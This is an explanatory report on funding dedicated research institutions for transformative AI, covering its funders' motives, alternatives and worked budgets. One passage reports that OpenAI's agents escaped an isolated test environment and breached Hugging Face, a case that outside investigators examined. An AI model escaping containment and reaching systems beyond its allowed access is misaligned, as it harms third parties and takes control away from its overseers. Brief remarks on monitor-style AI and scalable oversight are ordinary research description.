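# Funding a Dedicated Research Institution for Transformative AI: Private Donors, Governments and Governance

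## What these institutions are and who has funded them

A dedicated research institution for transformative AI is an organisation whose stated main purpose is to study artificial intelligence that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Only a few exist. Private donors funded the early ones in the 2000s and 2010s. Since 2023 governments have also funded such institutions, and the awards have grown. In July 2026 the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving granted $160 million to Resolution, a new non-profit based in Berkeley. In September Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to LawZero, a Montréal non-profit led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

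These institutions differ widely in what they do and what they cost, so a donor or minister who wants to found another has to decide early which kind to fund. The terms also need some care, starting with "transformative".

### What "transformative" means

The term "transformative AI" owes much of its popularity to Coefficient Giving, a funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, which used it from 2016 to define the scope of its AI grants. It meant AI that sets off a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser (2019) complained that most people who encountered this definition took it to mean something far smaller, probably because of talk of a "fourth industrial revolution". He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history to show the scale he meant. The change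 that followed the first industrial revolution was much larger than any around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. Open Philanthropy gave AI on that scale at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, a view that Muehlhauser himself called very contentious.

In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) compared four definitions of transformative AI and found all of them ambiguous to some degree. One requires "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" without saying what counts as radical. Another covers anything that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence (AI well above human ability), which would include a great deal of existing software. They proposed three levels of their own, all involving practically irreversible change, meaning change that no group could undo even with the will,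 knowledge and resources. Nuclear weapons brought such change to one domain, war and diplomacy, while electricity brought it to the whole economy and the industrial revolution to the conditions of human life in general.

Most definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a related idea, describe what a machine can do, usually by comparison with a person, whereas "transformative" describes what happens to society. Some people do define AGI by its economic results. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, cites one definition that requires $100 billion in profits and another that requires 10% growth in world output. A funder who writes "transformative" into a charter avoids having to decide whether some future system thinks like a human, but the word can be read loosely enough to cover almost anything. For example, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone mention a Deloitte report on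 how AI is "transforming" finance, and an institute could claim that studying this fits its charter.

"Dedicated" is also an awkward term because, read strictly, it excludes a programme inside a university, a ministry or a company. The Future of Humanity Institute, an early centre for this kind of research, was part of Oxford University, and the UK's AI Security Institute describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (though its GOV.UK page places it in the Cabinet Office). Both still belong in the group because each had its own name, staff and purpose. But a parent organisation can move them or shut them, a weakness that free-standing bodies don't have.

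### Four kinds of work

People often call all of this "AI safety", but the term is too vague to guide a grant. In *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, Wallsten (2026) lists at least four things that different communities mean by it: alignment research, tests for dangerous capabilities, reliability engineering for products already in use, and the design of governance institutions. The companies that sell the products do most of the reliability engineering. Dedicated institutions have taken on the other three, and some have also tried to build advanced models themselves.

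Strategy and governance research is the cheapest kind. It studies actors, incentives and rules, such as how companies or states behave in a race, or whether a published safety policy constrains the company that wrote it. Wallsten's model is the RAND Corporation, the American research institute where scholars and their associates worked out much of the vocabulary of nuclear strategy over about fifteen years, including deterrence and second-strike capability. He proposes about fourteen resident scholars on $12 million a year, and says they would need no access to any company's models or training data. The risk is that such a body produces good papers that nobody with power acts on. Wallsten takes this sort of doubt seriously, and discusses whether AI might be a problem that resists institutional solutions altogether.

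Alignment research uses mathematics and experiments to try to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. Theorists would like an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a given training method reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level if training runs long enough on enough data. According to Resolution, such proofs exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms, in which a program learns from rewards, but not for neural networks, the technology behind every leading model. Its researchers intend to prove results under simplifying assumptions, then change real training methods to bring them closer to the conditions the proofs assume. They say that every one of their research bets could fail. A funder's money would go mainly to researchers and computing power, and might not produce an answer.

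Testing means examining models built by someone else, usually a frontier lab, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind that trains the most capable models. The UK institute tests leading systems before their public release. Its American counterpart, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), evaluates them for safety and capability, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The work has become harder as models have turned into agents, programs that carry out long tasks without a person prompting each step. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on such evaluations, gave the example of an agent booking a flight in the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. Older methods would check only whether the agent had booked the right flight. It can do that and still make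 a serious mistake along the way, which a tester will miss without reading through every step. Testers also need a company's permission to access its models where no law compels the company to open them.

Building advanced models is the most expensive job and in one respect the most hazardous, because success means that another powerful AI system exists. LawZero justifies doing it on the grounds that its planned "Scientist AI" would be a different type of system, with no goals of its own. SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025) explains that the system would give the probability that an answer is correct, whereas an ordinary chatbot gives an answer. Scientist AI could also monitor other AI systems by estimating the probability that an agent's next action would do harm and blocking the action if that probability passed a set threshold. No one has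 yet shown that a system of this type can match the best commercial models. OpenAI also began as a non-profit that built models for the general benefit, and it is now one of the frontier labs.

### Who pays, and what they expect

Investors put in money in exchange for a share of ownership, expecting to get more money back. Much of the research described above gives them nothing to own. If a mathematician proves that a training method is safe and publishes the proof, every AI company can use it, including those that contributed nothing. Economists call such research a public good because it benefits people who don't pay for it, and markets therefore supply too little of it. By default, Resolution publishes openly and quickly, after checking for results that could help someone do harm. This is the right policy for making the research useful, but it gives investors no realistic prospect of profit.

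The shortage is only partial. Frontier labs pay for some alignment research themselves because they need their products to behave as intended, and a few parts of the work can be sold. The Alignment Project, a research fund that the UK institute runs with partners, separates grants from commercial investment. When it joined the fund, the Government of Canada (2025) said that researchers can apply for grants of up to C$1.8 million and for computing resources, while private funders offer venture capital for commercial alignment products. Venture capital might suit a company that sells monitoring software, but a group working on proofs needs a grant.

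Donors who seek no financial return fall into several groups, which behave differently. A single wealthy founder can decide alone and quickly, as Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen did when he set up the Allen Institute for AI. The weakness is that the institution depends on one person's interest and lifetime.

A grantmaking foundation employs staff to choose among projects, which makes it better able to judge technical work but, in principle, slower. In practice it can move quickly. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that six weeks passed between the first conversation and the confirmed grant. Foundations also tend to fund alongside others. LawZero opened in June 2025 with about $30 million from several donors, including Schmidt Sciences and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, enough to support a starting staff of 15 for about 18 months. A later gift from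 the Gates Foundation took the total past $35 million, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*.

A government can use taxes to fund an institution for decades, but it can also lose interest or be replaced. The Associated Press found that CAISSI has gone without a permanent leader for months and has stopped publishing its research. Britain, by contrast, is putting more money into its own institute. A government takes no dividend, but it usually expects something in return for its money, such as jobs, offices or a domestic industry.

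When governments fund an institution together, each wants a share of the benefits. Canada and Germany named LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation in a February 2026 declaration, which the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) presents chiefly as a matter of technological independence. The money followed seven months later. Under the plan LawZero (2026) announced, Germany gets an office in Berlin and Canada gets the computing infrastructure. LawZero chose to be a non-profit to insulate itself from both market and government pressures, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, but two governments will have supplied most of its money if the full award arrives.

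### The institutions so far

Some institutions in the table fit the definition only loosely. The Allen Institute, for example, does general AI research and has never focused solely on transformative AI. The four oldest received separate gifts over many years, so no single figure for them compares fairly with the recent awards. The American figure comes from the Associated Press, which puts it at about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget. That would make the British budget roughly $80 million. The other sums come from the funders, the recipients or, for the institute that does not yet exist, its proposer.

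| Institution | Founded | Main work | Funder | Sum | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (US) | 2000 | Alignment research, later governance | Private donors | Gifts over many years | Works mainly on policy and public communication |
| Future of Humanity Institute (UK) | 2005 | Strategy research | Donors and grantmakers, through Oxford University | Gifts and grants over many years | Oxford closed it in 2024 |
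| Allen Institute for AI (US) | 2014 | Building models, general AI research | Paul Allen | Gifts over many years | Non-profit that releases open models |
| OpenAI (US) | 2015 | Building models | A group of technology donors | Pledges and gifts over several years | Frontier lab with outside investors |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | 2023 | Testing, with some alignment research | UK government | £120 million in additional money, October 2026 | Growing |
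| CAISSI (US) | 2023 | Testing | US government | $10 million a year | No permanent director |
| LawZero (Canada) | 2025 | Building a new type of model | Foundations and donors, then Canada and Germany | About US$30 million at launch; up to C$300 million in 2026 | Expanding to Berlin |
| Resolution (US) | 2026 | Alignment research | Coefficient Giving | $108 million, plus $52 million on conditions | Hiring |
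| Wallsten's strategy institute (US) | Not yet | Strategy research | Would need an endowment | About $12 million a year | Proposal |

### Why computing power changed the question

For its first decade or so, this field needed little funding besides salaries. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute employed mathematicians and philosophers, who mainly need offices and time. A rich individual could easily fund such an institute, and Wallsten's proposed institute would still operate this way.

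The other kinds of work now need compute, the processing power used to train or run AI models. An institution can own the hardware, rent it, or use somebody else's model and pay by the token, a small unit of text. Resolution plans to buy tokens so that existing models can do part of the mathematical reasoning, and graphics processors for small and medium experiments. It rules out large training runs. LawZero, which wants to develop its own system, is setting up dedicated infrastructure with two data-centre companies, Hypertec and 5C. Training a model as capable as the best commercial ones would take hardware on an industrial scale, well beyond that of a university department.

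Compute can outweigh cash in an institution's funding, as the British government's planned AI Biosecurity Lab illustrates. The lab falls outside the table because its subject is biological threats and AI is only its tool. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) allots it £100 million of public money and adds up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. If the companies provide the full amount, the credits will be worth twice the state's contribution. Nobody had stated the terms of the credits when TVN24's *Pierwsza taka instytucja na świecie. Wielka Brytania przeznaczy miliony* reported the plan. This may be harmless for a biology lab, but it would be a greater concern for an institute that tests those same companies.

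Very large sums were being discussed before anyone was ready to spend them. In 2015 Sam Altman, later OpenAI's chief executive, said that if he were President Obama he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, remarked that this was four orders of magnitude more than the grant programme of the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from technology, which implies a programme of around $10 million. Resolution's grant alone is about sixteen times the size of that programme, but less than a five-hundredth of the sum Altman suggested.

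Funding alone may not give an institution access to the strongest models. Developers may keep these models from general release for long periods after finishing them, and Resolution's founders expect that a lab might refuse to share such a model with an outside group that lacks serious security, or might lack the authority to share it. A team of eighty can afford good security more easily than a team of ten, which is one reason the founders are creating a single large organisation. They hope it will have between 40 and 80 staff within two years.

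## Deciding whether a new institution is worth funding

A large new organisation is often the most expensive way to spend money meant for transformative AI. Whether to fund one depends on what else the money could do and why the funder wants it, since a donor who fears a catastrophe may accept ten years of failed proofs, but a minister who wants jobs probably won't.

### Why private donors pay

Many donors to this field say they want to prevent a disaster. Cari Tuna directs the philanthropy she shares with her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money. In Forbes India's *Change agents*, she compares AI to nuclear energy, which she says the United States regulated almost out of existence after early accidents. She argues that more thoughtful rules at the start might have prevented the accidents and left more room for innovation.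 According to Observer, she told Stanford that companies have strong incentives to make AI powerful, but "there aren't comparable incentives to ensure these systems are deployed and integrated safely". In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, describes the original bet as "a low probability, but a really big outcome", and a donor who reasons this way expects most grants to fail.

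Donors can support AI research out of scientific ambition without believing that AI could cause a catastrophe. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and his wife Wendy pay for AI2050, a fellowship programme for research that its website calls "typically hard to fund but socially beneficial".

Other donors want a say in how companies build the technology. In *OpenAI general support* (2017), Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) said it expected the benefits of its $30 million grant to come mainly from "our partnership with OpenAI" and less from the money itself. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype engineer who later gave to LawZero, had a similar aim when he invested in AI startups. "I want to displace money that doesn't care," he says in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*.

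Tallinn's investments also work as a hedge. He buys shares in AI companies and spends the proceeds on AI safety, so he can give more when those companies prosper. He thinks the world needs his donations more when AI advances faster. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic too. In early 2025 he and Tuna moved that stake, worth an estimated $500 million, into a non-profit vehicle so that any large return would go back into philanthropy.

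Donors seldom admit that they care about their reputation. Tuna came close to admitting it when she said that moving the stake would also "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". Berger counts looking weird as a downside of Coefficient's work, which suggests that funding AI safety did little for a donor's reputation ten years ago. It may do more now that the subject is fashionable.

### Why states pay

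The UK government cites security as its reason for funding an AI institute. In February 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and made national security and protection from crime founding principles of its approach to AI. In his statement on the institute, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the country could not have the prosperity it hoped for from AI without dealing with the risks.

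Ministers gave several reasons for the public money that LawZero announced in September 2026. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, praised the design's safety and said "we are strengthening our technological sovereignty", meaning that Canada and Europe would depend less on technology controlled elsewhere. His Canadian counterpart, Evan Solomon, wanted AI built "on Canadian terms". Mélanie Joly, Canada's industry minister, spoke of "good jobs". In such statements, governments usually call prestige "leadership", as Canada did when it joined Britain's Alignment Project in 2025.

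### Which motives last

When share prices fall, a donor who fears catastrophe still fears it but has less money to act on that fear. Berger expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public as planned. The Next Web's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) warns that a crash would shrink the budget for examining AI just as the case for examining it grew stronger. Tallinn's hedge assumes instead that wealth and need rise together. Which view is right depends on why prices fall. If AI progress has stalled, the research can probably wait, but if a serious accident has frightened investors or interest rates have risen, the research is still needed and there is less money for it.

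One person's motives are also fragile because people change their minds. By 2023, Tallinn thought his attempt to steer companies by investing in them had failed. A foundation with staff can outlast such changes. Berger joined to work on global health and was a bit sceptical of the interest in AI, but the AI programme grew under him.

Britain's support for national security research has survived one change of government. A Conservative government launched the institute in November 2023 to "explore all the risks", according to eWeek. The Labour government that followed kept it but ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech, so anyone hired to study bias lost their sponsor.

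Sovereignty as a motive has not yet had an equivalent test. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships* (2026) still gives it as the purpose of Solomon's trip to Berlin, but there had been no election in the meantime. Global News' *Canada-Germany AI declaration signals further drift away from U.S* links the partnership to American tariff threats and Canada's wish to rely less on the United States. Better relations with Washington could weaken the motive even if the risks from AI stayed the same.

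### The case for a new body

The argument for founding an independent institution has four premises:

1. Safety research is a public good.
2. AI companies pay for the parts that help their products and underfund the rest.
3. Researchers outside the companies can publish bad news more freely.
4. A new organisation would do the neglected work better than existing outsiders could with the same money.

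Advocates tend to dwell on the first three. Without the fourth, however, they have only made a case for funding outsiders of some kind.

The second premise is disputed. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, argues that AI companies collect the profits while society bears the harm, as when a chemical company pollutes a river. It also argues that competition pushes even well-meaning companies to cut corners. A commenter replied that a catastrophe would kill the developers too, so a rational and fully informed company might have no reason to race. On this view, the problem is that nobody can predict what wide use of AI will do over decades.

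The commenter has a point, but a company that expects most of the gain and would bear only a small part of the loss will still accept more risk than the public would. The reply also does little to weaken the case for research. If the problem is ignorance, the commenter's own remedy is to investigate how AI will develop and affect the world, which is what a dedicated institution would do.

Resolution makes a narrower claim about companies. Its founders believe that safety research inside the labs has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental, and that a researcher who joins to try something else will feel pulled towards urgent work on current systems. They have worked in such labs (Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution's research, was at OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain), but they were also using this argument to raise money.

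The founders' third premise is that "we might need to yell." The research may uncover only obstacles that suggest alignment is harder than the companies hope, and the founders think it is easier to be loud about that from outside them.

Outsiders have already examined one serious failure. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit with a $36 million grant from Coefficient. The Next Web reports that Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days before the joint report came out. Berger says this infrastructure would clearly not exist without philanthropy. But OpenAI chose to let the investigators in, and their independence would have been much less useful if the company had refused.

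Resolution's argument for the fourth premise relies on scale and on contact between fields. Its founders say that several non-profits already study alignment theory but none has changed how companies train the most advanced models, and that automating the research takes more engineering than a small group can manage. They also expect separate lines of work to fill each other's gaps. Timaeus, one of the two teams that formed Resolution, uses a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to study how a neural network changes during training. Developers might use this research to decide when to intervene, but not what behaviour to aim for. The other team, from the UK institute, worked on ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves, known as scalable oversight. That work might supply the aim.

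Speed matters because the founders think superintelligence could arrive within a few years. If it arrived in three years, separate groups that shared ideas every six months would have about six exchanges before then. However, a shared office could provide much of the contact that a merger would, and merging tends to make groups more alike. Resolution tries to limit this by giving each research director substantial control over hiring and direction.

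### Four other ways to spend the money

The obvious alternative to a new institution is to fund existing groups. In 2019 Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers. Coefficient's *2025 Letter from the CEO* implies that MATS is now one of its most important grantees. Resolution's award would cover 640 grants of that size. This comparison makes small grants look better than they are, because people remember MATS for its success and because Coefficient says that a shortage of talent and strategic clarity held back its early funding. Even so, making many small grants is a sensible way to find out which approach works when nobody knows in advance. Such grants suit theory and policy better than work that needs secure access to a company's best model.

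Universities are slower, and Resolution contrasts its plans with research "at academic speed". One of its founders, Daniel Murfet, gave up tenure in mathematics to direct research at Timaeus. But universities train researchers who still need substantial mentoring, which Resolution does not intend to do. Universities' shortage of computing power may also ease, as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori had bought and donated $108.3 million worth of computing capacity to universities and non-profits by mid-May 2026. A university can still close a centre, as Oxford did with the Future of Humanity Institute.

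Resolution's founders concede that joining a frontier lab would have given them model access, security and a view of what the company was training, all of which outsiders struggle to get. Research that depends on changing how the strongest models learn is probably better done inside a lab. But a donor can add little there, because the companies can already pay their own staff, and a gift for safety work may only replace money they would have spent anyway.

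Regulation is the only alternative that can compel a company to do something. Tallinn had come to favour it by 2023, when he said that governments should cap the computing power used to train new models. Tuna also thinks that managing the risks takes coordination across companies and countries. Berger argues for paying researchers first because governments move slowly and regulators could later hire the experts whom philanthropy has supported. On this view, a research body prepares for regulation more than it competes with it. If a good law were close to passing and lacked only advocates, a campaign for it would be a better use of the money.

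### Whose researchers, and which machines?

A new institution may take experienced researchers from existing ones. Resolution admits that a shortage of such researchers already limits how much funders can spend, and that Resolution may make the shortage worse. Irving was chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, and several colleagues from its alignment team are going with him to Resolution. Berger told Smith that state institutes have had a hard time keeping staff. In this case, money from Berger's own organisation helped to draw them away. Resolution's pay is well above non-profit and academic norms, and smaller groups will find it hard to match.

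The institution's founders reply that its recruits will achieve more together, and they plan to pass some money on to other organisations. They may be right, but a funder should still subtract what the recruits would have done in their old jobs from what they are expected to achieve at the new institution. Hiring a mathematician from an unrelated field is nearly all gain for alignment research, whereas hiring the head of a good safety team may be a net loss.

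Sceptics also argue that research on today's models may reveal little about the systems that eventually matter. In their view, if governments had spent a thousand times more on symbolic AI in the 1990s, nobody would understand general intelligence much better today. If a different technology leads to AGI, researchers might learn more about safety from a $1 million grant made once its design is clear than from Moskovitz's whole fortune spent now.

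This would be a strong argument for waiting if anyone could tell when to stop waiting. Some older work has already carried over. Years ago, at OpenAI and DeepMind, Irving helped to establish reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to guide its training. Resolution calls it today's primary alignment technique. A general result about learning may also outlive any one design, which favours theory over tests of a particular product. The sceptics could still be right about much of the other work. Human feedback is also an awkward success, because it helped to turn language models into products that companies could sell.

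### Does safety money speed up the race?

Several of the people who worried most about AI helped fund the companies that now build it. When OpenAI was a young non-profit, it approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy responded by proposing a larger grant of $10 million a year for three years to support OpenAI's general work. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week and push for alignment research.

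Open Philanthropy reasoned that transformative AI might come within twenty years, and that if it did, a group advancing the technology would have far more influence than groups that only studied the risks. OpenAI had other sources of money, so the grant would not make it dependent on one donor. Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

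Critics objected at once. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, the blogger Hoffman (2017) treated the grant as the purchase of a board seat. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, he argued that OpenAI presented short-term capabilities work as a route to safe superintelligence, and so drew attention and money away from groups that worked directly on alignment, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

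OpenAI became a frontier lab, but it is hard to establish how far the grant was responsible. OpenAI had other backers and would probably have grown without it. This makes the grant less to blame, but it also weakens the original case for it, because a donor has little influence over a company that can easily replace the donor's money. Open Philanthropy had planned to ask, before any renewal, whether the partnership had produced concrete changes at OpenAI. That was the right question, and a funder considering a similar deal should decide beforehand what would count as evidence of such changes.

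Tallinn faced the same difficulty with Anthropic, which Amodei and others founded after leaving OpenAI. Tallinn led its $124 million funding round in 2021 with mixed feelings. He told Semafor that he was glad to see a company focused on safety, but that "this is proliferation", because another competitor might speed up development. Two years later, Anthropic and other labs he had funded did not sign an open letter asking for a six-month pause, and he said that "Plan A failed". He still considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious of the labs.

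*Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, an online post, revived the dispute. Its author complained that the safety community had sent Anthropic engineers and money, and that the company had then moved towards commercial models for Amazon and the military. Tallinn replied in the discussion that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that without him venture capitalists would most likely have funded Anthropic from the start. He added that his investments pay for his philanthropy, which the world needs more if AI moves fast. He conceded that the criticism was fair if applied to the policy of all like-minded investors together rather than to his decision alone.

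The critic replied that Anthropic would have had a harder start without Tallinn and Moskovitz, and that an investor who appears to endorse a company may find it harder to speak against it later. Tallinn agreed that friendly investors might have helped with early recruitment. He also acknowledged that he cannot easily sell shares in private companies, so the profits from his plan may come too late if transformative AI arrives soon.

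Tallinn's strongest point is that others would have supplied the capital if he hadn't. If so, his investment did little to speed up the race, but it also did little to displace careless investors, which was his original purpose. The remaining benefit is the profit he can give away. His argument also applies less well to a new non-profit, because few investors want to fund research that can't be sold. The risk that a non-profit will speed up the race depends on what it works on. An institute that studies treaties gives AI companies almost nothing they could use to build faster, while one that trains an advanced model might. Alignment theory falls somewhere in between, since a method that makes a model more reliable can also make it more profitable.

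### A decision test

A new body beats the best alternative if its results, minus what its staff would have achieved elsewhere and minus any harm from faster AI development, are worth more than the same money would buy in another form. Nobody can calculate this precisely, but a funder can check whether these conditions hold:

1. Companies have little commercial reason to do the work, and existing groups could not do it with a bigger grant. If they could, the funder should enlarge the grant.
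2. The researchers need daily contact, shared security or pooled computing power. Otherwise several small groups or university programmes would give more variety for the money.
3. Enough senior recruits would come from outside safety research, or would achieve much more together than apart. If the founders can hire only by emptying other good teams, training new researchers should come first.
4. The institution can get the access it needs without giving a company control over what it publishes. If it cannot, the funder should consider supporting a law that compels access, or leave that work to researchers inside the labs.
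5. The results would still be useful if the leading technology changed, or would arrive soon enough to affect the systems in use now.
6. Competitors could not use the output to build more powerful systems faster than anyone could make them safe. An institution that trains its own models has the most to prove here.
7. The funder's reason for paying would survive a stock-market fall, a new director or an election for as long as the research takes. A five-year programme that depends on next year's share price needs its money set aside at the start.

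## Estimating the cost

By the estimates below, a strategy institute of twenty people costs about $6 million a year, and a laboratory of two hundred that trains its own mid-sized models costs more than $230 million. Both figures come from a simple formula:

yearly cost = staff × full cost per person + compute + security + overhead

Staff means everyone on the payroll, including the people who run the office. The full cost of a staff member is their salary plus the other costs of employing them, which include benefits, payroll tax and recruitment. Resolution's *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*, a job advertisement from September 2026, lists benefits that include health insurance and a pension contribution of 4% of salary. The budgets below assume that these additional employment costs total 20% of salaries.

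Compute covers hardware and tokens. The budgets assume that renting one graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that trains and runs most AI models, costs $3 an hour, or about $26,000 for a full year.

The security budget covers protected networks, outside audits and safe storage of models and results. Much of this cost is fixed. If a secure system costs $2 million a year, an institute of sixty spends about $33,000 per person and a team of ten spends $200,000. The engineers who run the system count as staff, and they are expensive. Resolution offered between $346,000 and $930,000 for an IT and security post, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, a job site.

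Overhead is everything else, such as rent, lawyers, accountants, insurance and travel. It is easiest to estimate as a share of staff costs.

### What researchers earn

Frontier labs pay partly in shares, so their salaries understate what a non-profit has to compete with. OpenAI advertised an alignment research post in San Francisco at $295,000 to $500,000 a year plus equity. Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on personnel in one quarter for about 5,300 people, or about $1.3 million per person at an annual rate (Hale, 2026, *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*). Nearly two-thirds was stock, which leaves roughly $450,000 in cash. The average includes sales and office staff, so it is only a rough guide to what a researcher gets.

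Early employees have done far better than the average. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* reports that holders of Anthropic share options had paper gains of $119 billion at the end of September 2026. Hill, a marketplace for private shares, estimated that 598 employees other than the founders would each hold at least $100 million after the company's stock-market listing. Hill modelled this number because the filing does not disclose individual holdings, but no non-profit could match such wealth even if the true number were much lower.

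Most non-profits advertise salaries below or around OpenAI's base pay. The Alignment Research Center, a small theory group in Berkeley, offers $150,000 to $400,000, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board. Future of Life (2025) advertised a research engineer role at $140,000 to $210,000. Convergent Research, a non-profit that sets up scientific organisations, offers $200,000 to $350,000 for senior strategy work, according to EQL Tech's *AI Resilience Partner* (2026).

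Public employers tend to pay less. UC Berkeley's *Assistant Research Scientist* (2026) lists a salary of $124,200 to $156,000 for a post at the university's AI safety centre. Britain's AI Security Institute has recruited over 100 technical staff. If its yearly budget is roughly $80 million, it has at most $800,000 per person, which also has to cover computing, grants, testing and administration.

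Resolution pays unusually well for a non-profit. Its five grades in Berkeley pay $236,000, $346,000, $451,000, $670,000 and $930,000. Someone who can complete a well-defined project typically joins at one of the two lowest grades, and someone who can lead a larger and vaguer area joins at the third. Remote engineers get $141,000 to $738,000, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Research Engineer*. An AI wrote that site's summaries, but the in-person salaries match Resolution's own advertisement. The middle grades fall within OpenAI's advertised salary range and the top two are above it, so a researcher who chooses Resolution over a frontier lab mainly gives up shares in the lab.

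### Three worked budgets

Every figure in this table depends on assumptions. The average salary in the last two columns combines Resolution's advertised pay with an assumed mix of grades.

| | 20-person strategy institute | 60-person alignment institute | 200-person laboratory training mid-sized models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average salary | $190,000 | $325,000 | $325,000 |
| Full cost per person (salary plus 20%) | $228,000 | $390,000 | $390,000 |
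| Staff × full cost per person | $4.6 million | $23.4 million | $78.0 million |
| Compute | $0.2 million | $15.1 million | $129.1 million |
| Security | $0.1 million | $2.0 million | $10.0 million |
| Overhead (share of staff cost) | $1.1 million (25%) | $3.5 million (15%) | $15.6 million (20%) |
| **Total a year** | **$6.0 million** | **$44.0 million** | **$232.7 million** |
| Total per person | $0.30 million | $0.73 million | $1.16 million |

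The strategy institute has fourteen researchers paid an average of $220,000 and six support staff paid $120,000. Each person gets $10,000 a year for AI tools. Overhead is a larger share than elsewhere because even a small institute needs an accountant, a lawyer and an office, and because strategists have to travel and hold meetings to get people to act on their work. Wallsten's proposal of $12 million for about fourteen resident scholars would cost twice as much, so $6 million is probably near the lower end. Even $6 million would need several backers. Coefficient Giving's grants for AI governance typically run from $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Request for Proposals*, so the institute would need at least three grants of the largest size.

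The alignment institute has 48 researchers and engineers, with 20, 15, 8, 4 and 1 in Resolution's grades from lowest to highest. The other twelve employees are operations staff paid $198,000 each, the salary in the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Operations Staff*. Each technical employee uses $150,000 worth of tokens a year, which comes to $7.2 million, and renting 300 GPUs all year adds $7.9 million. The token figure is the least certain number in the budget. If researchers learned to use ten times as many tokens productively, the total budget would rise from $44 million to about $109 million with no new hires.

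The laboratory keeps the same proportions of staff and the same spending on tokens per technical employee, which comes to $24 million. It also rents 4,000 GPUs all year for $105 million. To see what those GPUs can do, take a common rule of thumb: training a model takes about 6 × parameters × training tokens arithmetic operations, where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. For a mid-sized model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, that gives

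6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

If each GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, the run takes about 4.4 million GPU-hours and costs $13 million. The laboratory's 4,000 GPUs would finish it in about 46 days. That is an eighth of the year's GPU budget, and the rest goes on experiments, failed runs and further training after the main run. A funder told that a model "cost $13 million to train" can therefore expect the laboratory that trained it to cost many times more. The higher security figure allows for protecting the finished model from theft.

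### How Resolution compares

Resolution's founders set out to raise $100 million to $150 million, and Coefficient, initially the only funder, awarded them slightly more. In Pirate Wires (2026), Coefficient's chief executive called the award "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". It has a base of $108 million, which includes a small budget for grants to other groups. The remaining $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs.

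If the whole $160 million lasted three years and paid for 60 staff, it would come to about $0.9 million per person a year. Resolution announced no period for the grant, so three years is an assumption. The annual figure would be about $1.3 million per person over two years and $0.7 million over four. The headcount is also a guess, set at the midpoint of the 40 to 80 staff the founders want within two years.

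On the three-year assumption, the alignment budget in the table would cost $132 million, between the base and the full award. The base alone provides $36 million a year. After salaries, security and overhead, that would leave about $7 million for compute, half of what the budget allows. The full award would leave about $24 million. If Resolution hired well but never met its conditions, it could pay its staff but would struggle to automate much of their research, which is central to its plan.

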